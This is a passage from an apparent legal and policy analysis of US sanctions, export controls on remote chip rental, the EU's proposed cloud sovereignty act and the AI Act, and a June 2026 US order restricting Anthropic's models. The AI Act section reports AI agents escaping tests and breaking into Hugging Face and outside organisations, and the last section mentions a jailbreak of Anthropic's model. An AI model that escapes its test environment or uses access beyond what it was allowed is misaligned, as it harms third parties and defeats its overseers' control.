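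Suppose a Dutch university buys email from the Irish subsidiary of an American provider, and the United States puts the university on its sanctions list. The Irish company is not a US person and could, in principle, continue the service on its own. But it could not use updates that the parent supplied for this customer or ask the parent's engineers in Seattle to repair a fault, and the parent could not approve the arrangement. The United States could also threaten to list the Irish company for helping the university. Unless the subsidiary can run the whole service without its parent, the university will probably lose its email, even though no American order binds its supplier directly.

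The EU could use its blocking statute to forbid the Irish company from complying with American sanctions, but only if it added those sanctions to the statute's annex.

Replacing the American parent with a European owner would not free the hardware from export controls either, since the EAR follow the chips.

### Pledges, local clouds, keys and ownership

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, and to put this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. Milward offered Britain similar protection, saying Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end".

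Microsoft's pledge to litigate has some value, since the company fought the Dublin email warrant for years. But it could withhold those emails during the case because the two sides had agreed on how it could appeal. Sanctions normally apply from the day the government announces them, and a provider would have to persuade a judge to suspend them. Dresser failed to get such a suspension during the 1982 pipeline dispute. The pledge also concerns orders to stop operations, so it would not obviously cover the general ban on serving a listed person under which Khan lost his email.

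Encryption keys held only by the customer protect the contents of stored files better than a pledge does, but the provider can still cut off access to the files. Such keys are also less useful for AI, because a model normally has to process readable text.

Customers can avoid an immediate cut-off by running the software themselves. Milward mentioned Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". A disconnected system becomes easier to attack the longer it goes without updates, and the newest AI models may not be available to run locally.

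American companies also sell "sovereign" clouds with more local control. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026 with separate companies, European managers and separate infrastructure, but Amazon still owns it. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's software, so it has no American parent to receive an order. Bleu still needs Microsoft to supply new versions of the software.

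A cloud provider under full European ownership has no American parent, but foreign courts can still reach it if it does business abroad. In September 2025 a Canadian judge upheld an order requiring the French provider OVH to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. The judge relied on OVH's presence in Canada. European providers also buy American chips. If a US denial order cut off their supply, the effect would be gradual, as equipment aged and they could not replace it.

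| Arrangement | Could a US order to an American company expose readable data? | Could it stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud in a European data centre | Yes | Yes |
| The same cloud with a pledge to litigate | Yes, if the provider loses | Yes, unless a judge suspends the order |
| The same cloud with keys that only the customer holds | Not from encrypted files | Yes |
| American software that the customer runs disconnected | Usually not | Not immediately, but support and updates would end |
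| American software that a European-owned company runs | Usually not | Not immediately, but support and updates would end |
| European provider with its own software | Usually not | Only by cutting off chips and other American supplies |

Encryption may be enough for an archive of confidential files, but an emergency service needs a system that can keep running, even if it is less convenient or more expensive.

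### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), usually called CADA. The Commission wanted to address a shortage of data centres in Europe and reliance on a few foreign cloud providers, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). The proposal therefore combines measures to speed up data centre construction with rules on what public bodies buy.

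It centres on four levels of "Union assurance". Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* explains that assessors would consider how far a service can operate on its own, who controls it, how resilient it is and how exposed it is to the law of countries outside the EU. This goes beyond ordinary cybersecurity certification, under which an American cloud can score very well even though its parent company must obey the US government.

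Raconteur describes a single EU-wide assessment, linked to a mechanism that would steer government contracts towards providers that meet the standard. The proposal would affect how easily American clouds could sell to public bodies, but would not ban them from the European market. In *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), Jones Day expects immediate and material consequences for large American cloud and software companies. It also notes the proposal's "open source first" principle for public purchasing, which would be a problem for any company that sells closed software, including European ones.

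CADA was still a proposal in early December 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before it becomes law, and either can change the assurance levels.

American providers criticised the proposal from the day it appeared. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, says that the Commission used its central term 72 times without defining it. This is a serious drafting problem. If "sovereignty" means that a service must keep running despite a foreign order, an American company could try to comply by setting up a separate local operation, but technical changes would not satisfy a definition that requires European ownership.

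Another objection is that the requirements could breach the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, to which the EU and the United States both belong. For the contracts it covers, the agreement forbids governments to treat one locally established supplier worse than another because it is foreign-owned. There is an exception for purchases indispensable for national security. That exception fits a defence ministry's cloud much better than a town library's, so the EU's legal position would depend on how many contracts required the higher levels.

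Member states had already disagreed on the same question in an earlier plan for cloud security certificates. France wanted the highest certificate to require immunity from foreign law. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several others objected that this could shut out good suppliers and divide the market, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. Their concern about cost is reasonable, because a provider with fewer customers has to recover more of its expenses from each one. Khan's case gives the French side a better argument than it had in 2024, though it supports backup systems for critical services more clearly than it supports buying everything from European suppliers.

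### Europe's own bans on services

Europeans worried about losing American services, but the EU had itself restricted services to Russia. In October 2022 it banned IT consultancy for Russian companies and the Russian government. In December 2023 it extended the ban to business management and industrial design software, including online versions. Russian resellers said in March 2024 that Microsoft would suspend dozens of cloud products for Russian companies as a result.

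The EU extended the ban to AI and high-performance computing services in October 2025. It covers access to AI models and to platforms for training or running them. National authorities can permit some exceptions.

These rules explicitly regulate remote access. A German company that rents AI chips to a firm in Moscow is providing a banned service, even if the chips never leave Frankfurt. BIS had said since 2009 that a similar American rental was normally outside its export rules.

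The ban also applies if the German company's chips are in Johor, because EU sanctions bind EU companies abroad. It does not bind the Singaporean-owned operator there, even if it uses European equipment. The EU claims authority over its own companies and over business in its territory, but not generally over foreign owners of European goods. This claim is formally narrower than the American one, but Nayara's experience shows how far it can reach when the same few providers serve the whole world.

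### The AI Act's reach abroad

The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies, because it covers any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is established. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The thousand H100s in Johor could in theory reach this level in

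10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 10 million seconds, or about 117 days.

In practice training would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. If the Chinese customer then offered the model in Europe, it would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties would not apply if the customer offered the same model, trained on the same chips, only in China.

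The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the Commission began by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

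The Commission soon focused on two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

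### Does the Act cover a test in California?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In his view, an agent that escapes from a test has not been put into service.

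An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules in the testing phase, but said that they become enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The official's position resembles the effects ground of jurisdiction, so international law might well allow the EU to make such a rule. But the AI Act may not contain one, because it mostly depends on whether a product is placed on the market, not on whether it causes harm.

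The Commission also argued to Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties last for a model's "entire lifecycle", beginning with its large pre-training run. This argument is plausible for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, since nobody could assess the risks of training once it was over, but it is less convincing for a model that the developer never releases.

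An OpenAI "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, according to a company report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The paper argues that the EU AI Act may cover such models even though they are used only internally. One obstacle is that the Act defines putting a system into service partly as supplying it for "own use in the Union", and a research team in San Francisco would be using it outside the Union.

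The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test environment, so this exclusion seems not to apply, even though Hugging Face's systems were real. On the text's ordinary meaning, Scannell's reading is stronger for an unreleased model that a company tests outside the EU. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on sale in Europe, or if it can show that the company neglected duties it owed for its other models.

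Reporting duties raise the same difficulty. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

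### Conditions of entry and bans that follow a product

A company can avoid most of the AI Act by staying out of the European market. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld some of its AI models from Europe because it considered the regulations too unpredictable. Europeans could not use the models, while customers in Malaysia were unaffected. If the Commission orders a model's withdrawal, the order likewise applies only in the EU.

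A company can avoid a condition of market entry by staying out of that market, but a buyer of American chips cannot escape US export controls by ending its trade with the United States. If an operator in Johor did so, its H100s would still be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). American restrictions also mainly burden people outside the United States, who have no vote there. For these reasons, a condition of entry is easier to defend in international law than a ban that still applies to a product after it is sold abroad, even when both influence how a foreign company behaves.

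The difference is smaller in practice for a company that needs the European market. To sell there, a developer may have to change how it trains and tests models in California, and it will usually not build a separate version for other markets. The AI Act also covers some foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, even if the companies never sold the systems there.

Since March 2024 the EU has also required its exporters to include a clause in many contracts for sensitive goods that forbids buyers in most other countries to resell the goods to Russia. In 1982 the European Community told Washington that a buyer's signature on this kind of contract gave a government no more authority abroad. The EU still avoids claiming that authority directly, since it penalises European exporters that leave out the clause but not foreign buyers that break it.

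## Offshore rental by Chinese firms and the bill to control it, 2023 to 2026

The EU banned the rental of AI computing power to Russian companies in 2025. The United States had no such ban for Chinese companies, though members of Congress had been trying since 2024 to give the Bureau of Industry and Security the power to impose one. How much that power would matter depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent, and there is no public record of that.

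### How much Chinese companies rent

One widely used estimate is that Chinese companies rent computing power equal to that of 670,000 H100 chips, which would add about 60 per cent to what they have from other sources. The estimate comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article in the newsletter The Substrate, and also appears in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

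King made two calculations. The lower one, 670,000, is based on rentals that journalists have reported. The upper one starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold between 2022 and the end of 2025 amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents. King removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power, which left 16 million, and then removed the data centres that serve the leading American AI developers, which left 11 million. After looking more closely at the smaller buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent.

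Chinese companies could be renting 9 million only if nobody else rented any. King thinks the figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. It could be higher, because journalists do not hear about every contract, or lower, because some reports describe plans that may change. According to King, analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk ran a simulation with many different assumptions and arrived at about 1 million.

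The 60 per cent is less certain than the 670,000, because it also depends on how much computing power China already has. It implies a base of

670,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

That is close to the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, a figure implied by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it put at about a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply. The 60 per cent therefore seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000, or roughly a third of a total of about 2 million. The rentals would add about 34 per cent to that total.

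ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a still larger total of 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. A companion article reached nearly the same number by counting chips. The rentals would add 24 per cent to that total, or somewhat more if it already includes some rented chips. Rental is large on any of these estimates, but the 60 per cent figure should not be treated as a measurement.

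### Lawful rentals and alleged smuggling

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips within months of the first controls. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek, a voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. The blacklist restricted what suppliers could send to iFlytek, but renting chips did not require sending it anything. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, and that these chips were in the United States.

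Later deals were much bigger. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider, in a deal that Carnegie Endowment (2026) values at $1.2 billion. The report adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, and that these arrangements are neither secret nor illegal.

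ByteDance has planned an even larger rental in Malaysia, from a company called Aolani Cloud. The Decoder describes about 500 computing systems containing 36,000 B200 chips, with hardware costing more than 2.5 billion dollars. Aolani's investors include a Singaporean venture capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had been renting H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The arrangement closely resembles the Johor example but involves 36 times as many chips.

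Nvidia had no objection. It told Tom's Hardware that its staff check every cloud partner before the partner receives any chips (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the Tencent and ByteDance deals together equal about 116,000 H100s, or a sixth of King's lower figure.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, is a more doubtful case. It bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, according to news reports from October 2025, and put them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls, and Singapore police had opened their own inquiry. Nvidia said it had visited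 Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that chips had gone missing.

The allegations against Megaspeed raise three separate legal questions. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer was lawful, but shipping the same chips on to China without a licence would have been a crime. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed licences to sell it the chips, whether or not the chips left Malaysia.

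King's figure of 670,000 rented chips is easy to confuse with Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled ones. Epoch's figure is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The United States needs a new rule to stop lawful rentals, but smuggling is already illegal, so stopping it requires more inspectors and better records. A ban on rentals alone might make smuggling more profitable, since Chinese companies would have fewer ways to get access to the chips.

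Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a particular data centre. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as King's total for all Chinese rentals, but lists the chips' owner as unknown. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) say in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's business with ByteDance made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub, but that does not show who rents any particular building there.

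### Three versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The bill to control these rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access by amending ECRA, the statute that gives BIS its powers. The House of Representatives passed a first version, H.R. 8152 (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024), in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it.

Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced a new version of the bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. His original text, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, required no finding of risk and let the Commerce Department add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House narrowed the text before passing it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Nobody spoke against it in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

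In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a much narrower bill, S. 3519. The table compares the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) with the two versions that the House passed. The Commerce Control List is BIS's list of the goods, software and technology it specifically controls. Many ordinary American products are subject to the EAR without being on that list.

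| | H.R. 8152 (2024) | H.R. 2683 (2026) | S. 3519 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Items on the Commerce Control List | All items subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Persons covered | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
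| State of mind | Not specified | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not specified |
| Finding of risk | The use "may pose" a serious risk | The Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose" a serious risk | The Secretary determines that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | None | After ten years |

The text of H.R. 2683 before the House covered any foreign person, so it would let BIS regulate access by a company in Canada or Germany. But one of the bill's cosponsors, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that it covered only "foreign persons of concern" from countries such as China and Russia, which is the Senate's definition.

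The wording on state of mind is odd, since it is hard to see how anyone could use a supercomputer negligently, though it makes more sense for a provider that carelessly lets in the wrong customer. H.R. 2683 leaves the standard for criminal guilt unchanged. BIS can normally impose civil fines for export violations without proving fault, so the wording might help a provider that checked a customer properly but was deceived.

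The finding of risk is probably the most important difference between the two bills for BIS. Under H.R. 2683, the Secretary could act on a plausible prediction. S. 3519 could require BIS to wait until a use has done some harm, or at least until it has evidence from similar cases. Its examples include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The 2024 version covered models that "could" have such effects, along with quantum computers and hacking tools.

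Neither current bill would by itself create a licence requirement. Latham & Watkins explain that BIS would first have to write rules on which items and customers need a licence. BIS could also act more quickly against a single company, because both bills add remote access to the provision that authorises is-informed letters. Under either bill, BIS would have to tell Congress about planned regulations and their effect on the economy, but would not need its approval. The Senate bill specifically requires BIS to report on the competitiveness of American cloud companies. It also requires a public report within a year on matters such as privacy, compliance costs and licensing delays.

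### Why the House bill could cover AI models

H.R. 2683 defines access broadly and covers a broad set of items. An American company's unpublished AI model is subject to the EAR, and someone abroad who types a question into it uses it through a network connection. BIS's 2014 opinion that using software online is not an export would no longer matter, because the bill would regulate the access itself.

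H.R. 2683 appears to cover chatbots, although one could object that their users only receive answers and never gain access to the model. The 2024 version addressed this objection by covering access "to use the functions of the item", words that H.R. 2683 leaves out. But someone who rents a chip also gets only its functions, and a reading that excluded rented chips would defeat the bill's purpose. H.R. 2683 also makes the Secretary assess the "use of the item". The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the bill as covering both SaaS and IaaS, although it thinks the required finding of risk might leave some services unaffected.

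The Senate bill excludes chatbots because it uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of IaaS. A chatbot's user does not rent a machine and cannot install software on it. For the bill to cover a chatbot, the model would also have to be on the Commerce Control List, and BIS removed the classification for model weights in November 2026.

The same definition leaves a gap in the Senate bill, which would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model but not one that trains the same model on a managed platform. An operator might therefore avoid the law by managing the operating system for its customers and selling the service as PaaS.

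IAPS wants to close this gap by adding PaaS while still covering only items on the Commerce Control List. It argues that a power to control the use of every item subject to the EAR through any online service could give the government sweeping authority over ordinary software. The proposal is a sensible compromise for training, but its wording would need more work. It includes managed services that let a customer "operate" an AI model, which could be read to cover a service that runs someone else's finished model, and that is close to the SaaS the amendment otherwise leaves out.

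IAPS does not oppose a power over SaaS in principle. In its brief, published after the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may do about online access to models. BIS would then have less reason to rely on powers written for other purposes.

### What the bills would mean in Johor

*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) uses almost the same example as the Johor rental, a Chinese firm renting chips in an overseas data centre. The table shows when BIS could require a licence under each bill, assuming the Secretary has made the necessary finding of risk.

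| Service | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company rents the machines and installs its own software | Yes | Yes |
| It trains its model on a platform that the operator manages | Yes | No |
| Its subsidiary in Thailand rents the machines | Yes | Yes, because of its parent |
| An independent Thai company rents the machines | Yes | No |
| The Chinese company uses an American chatbot online | Probably | No |

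If the customer were training a model to design missiles, the Secretary could probably make the finding under either bill. A model that recommends shoes is harder to treat as a serious risk. Under H.R. 2683, BIS might argue that any Chinese company with this much computing power could later use it for something dangerous. That argument would be much weaker under S. 3519, because the company's use of the chips would not have demonstrated that risk.

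Both bills would apply to the operator because its chips are subject to the EAR, but neither would give the United States any new way to enforce its rules in Malaysia.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue that renting a chip can produce the same result as owning one. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, argued that the bill had become more urgent since the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

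This argument works well for training, because a customer can download the finished model and keep it after the rental ends. It is weaker for running a model, because the operator can stop a customer that misuses rented chips, which a chip seller cannot do, and because some of the work may have little to do with China. ByteDance makes about a quarter of its revenue abroad and planned to use the Malaysian chips partly for customers outside China, according to the Decoder report.

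Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), which has four signatories, argues for the bill on military grounds. It cites a CSET study of thousands of AI contracts from the Chinese armed forces, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. The study is a good reason not to treat a private Chinese company's work as harmless, but it does not show that any of these suppliers used rented American chips.

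The letter also calls the bill a "measured" update that creates no new restrictions. It is true that BIS would have to write the restrictions, but H.R. 2683 would give the agency authority over any foreign person's online use of almost any American product, subject only to the Secretary's view of the risk. The letter's description fits the Senate bill much better.

### The industry's objections

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with 80 member companies, warned congressional leaders in a September 2025 letter that the bill could make American companies less competitive. ITI (2025) asked Congress to limit the bill to specific concerns, such as computing power, quantum technology and malicious cyber activity, and acknowledged that McCormick and Wyden's Senate version included some improvements. The Senate bill has no separate category for quantum computers, but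 it is far more specific about services and customers than the House bill.

The objection to the House bill's scope is strong. A software company with customers in 100 countries could not tell from the bill which of them might one day need a licence. BIS could solve the problem by writing a narrow rule, but a later administration could widen it without going back to Congress. Foreign customers might reasonably worry about this too, even in countries on good terms with the United States.

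Companies would also face the cost of changing how they work. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that cloud providers have built their compliance systems on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. Providers would have to find out who owns their customers and perhaps what those customers are doing. Latham & Watkins advise customers to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. Such a delay could cost a company that trains a model over several months more than the paperwork would.

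Even the Senate bill would require providers to check some customers who turn out not to be covered. As with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer checks, a minimum threshold for computing power would spare most providers of ordinary servers these checks.

ITI's argument about competitiveness is less convincing for AI chips. Unlike the 2024 proposal, both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would restrict access to the chips no matter who operates them, so a Malaysian or Japanese operator with Nvidia hardware would face the same restriction as Oracle. Customers could still turn to Chinese chips, and ITI wrote that China was tripling its production capacity. But the estimates from the Council on Foreign Relations and Epoch AI suggest that China could replace only a small part of the American supply before 2028.

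### Does the bill show that BIS lacked the power?

McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on chips they use remotely. If that is correct, the bill would fill a gap in the law, and any attempt by BIS to regulate remote access without it would look unlawful. A provider challenging BIS in court could point out that Congress had considered granting this power and had not done so.

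Other supporters were more careful. Amo told the House that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, and the supporters' letter used the same word. IAPS expects the bill to "clarify" BIS's authority. The bill's existence does not show whether BIS already has this authority, because Congress sometimes passes laws to give an agency a new power and sometimes to settle an argument about a power it may already have.

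American courts usually give little weight to bills that have not passed. In a 1990 pension case, the Supreme Court said that people can draw several equally reasonable conclusions from Congress's failure to act, including that existing law already does what the bill proposed. The Court has sometimes been more willing to consider such failures. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned power stations, it counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar programmes against the government. But the House passed the Remote Access Security Act twice and the Senate did not vote on it, so Congress had not rejected it.

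ECRA itself provides better evidence. It authorises controls on exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of US persons, but does not list remote access, and BIS has treated rented computing power as a service since 2009. Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), a law firm's commentary, also concluded that the government could regulate the export of chips but not remote access to them. This suggests that BIS had no general power to require a licence just because a foreigner logs in.

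McCormick's statement is still too broad, because BIS had several narrower powers. It could use the end-use controls described in its May 2025 guidance, or license the chips themselves with conditions on remote access. The bill is very weak evidence of how far BIS can go with these powers. BIS issued the November 2026 rule without the bill, relying on its control over the supply of chips.

Passing the Senate bill could create a new argument against BIS's authority. If Congress gave BIS power over IaaS for customers tied to four countries, a court might infer that Congress had deliberately withheld power over SaaS or over other customers. Congress could avoid this by stating that the law does not reduce any authority BIS already has.

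### Voluntary reports and the defence bill

On 26 June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, proposed a much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Moolenaar was also an original cosponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, according to FDD Action (2026), which was still asking Congress to pass that bill in June.

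Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that the measure would give American companies "the legal clarity they need". US privacy law does limit what some providers may tell the government about their customers without a court order. Under the measure, a provider that saw signs of a weapons project could report it with less fear of being sued.

But a voluntary system depends on providers reporting customers who pay them, and an IaaS provider usually cannot see what its customers are computing. The reports also would not show how much Chinese companies rent in total, because a Chinese company that rents chips for an ordinary commercial model is not misusing them. The operator in Johor would have little reason to take part.

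Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have also tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year and that often carries unrelated measures. McCormick and Wyden offered their text as an amendment to the Senate's bill for the 2026 fiscal year. The amendment did not become law, and they introduced S. 3519 as a separate bill in December 2025. In March 2026 both S. 3519 and the House's bill were waiting in the Senate Banking Committee.

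The 2027 defence bill was another chance to pass the remote access measure. A Senate committee approved its version in June 2026, and the House passed its own in July. In August BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, sent Congress a detailed list of provisions that it supported or opposed. The list did not mention remote access, which suggests that neither version contained the measure, although negotiators can add provisions later. Debate over AI chips continued in the autumn, when the former congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress not to harm the chip industry through the defence bill.

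In the first week of December 2026, neither the Remote Access Security Act nor the Cloud Security Act was law. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December.

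## The US order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

By June 2026 Congress had not given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a general power over remote access. On 12 June its parent department, the Department of Commerce, nonetheless told Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could use its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

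### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an is-informed letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under BIS's rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian student in Texas and some of Anthropic's engineers.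 If using a model online counts as an export, the order also covered an American in Toronto, because it applied to every destination.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

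Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

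On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to actively look for and deal with security problems. The company also said publicly that it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials about serious flaws in its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

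### Two accounts of the flaw

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards, and the government learned of it. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official called export controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

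Anthropic gave a very different account on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and reported that they found the same flaws. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

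If Anthropic's tests were sound, this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the company ran the tests and had an interest in the result. It also left out of its first statement that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June and said that every model it tested could do the same. It did not address in either statement the accusation that it refused to act when officials first asked.

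The government's account is harder to check because Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government could still have discovered a problem later, but the accusation of recklessness is less convincing.

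Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. This is a reason to suspect that the government singled out Anthropic, though it does not prove that officials invented the security concern.

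### The powers that Lutnick cited

International law posed little obstacle because Anthropic is an American company, and the United States could regulate its services on the ordinary ground of nationality. It did not need to rely on the claim over foreign-held goods that Europeans had resisted in 1982. The harder question was whether American law gave the Commerce Department this power.

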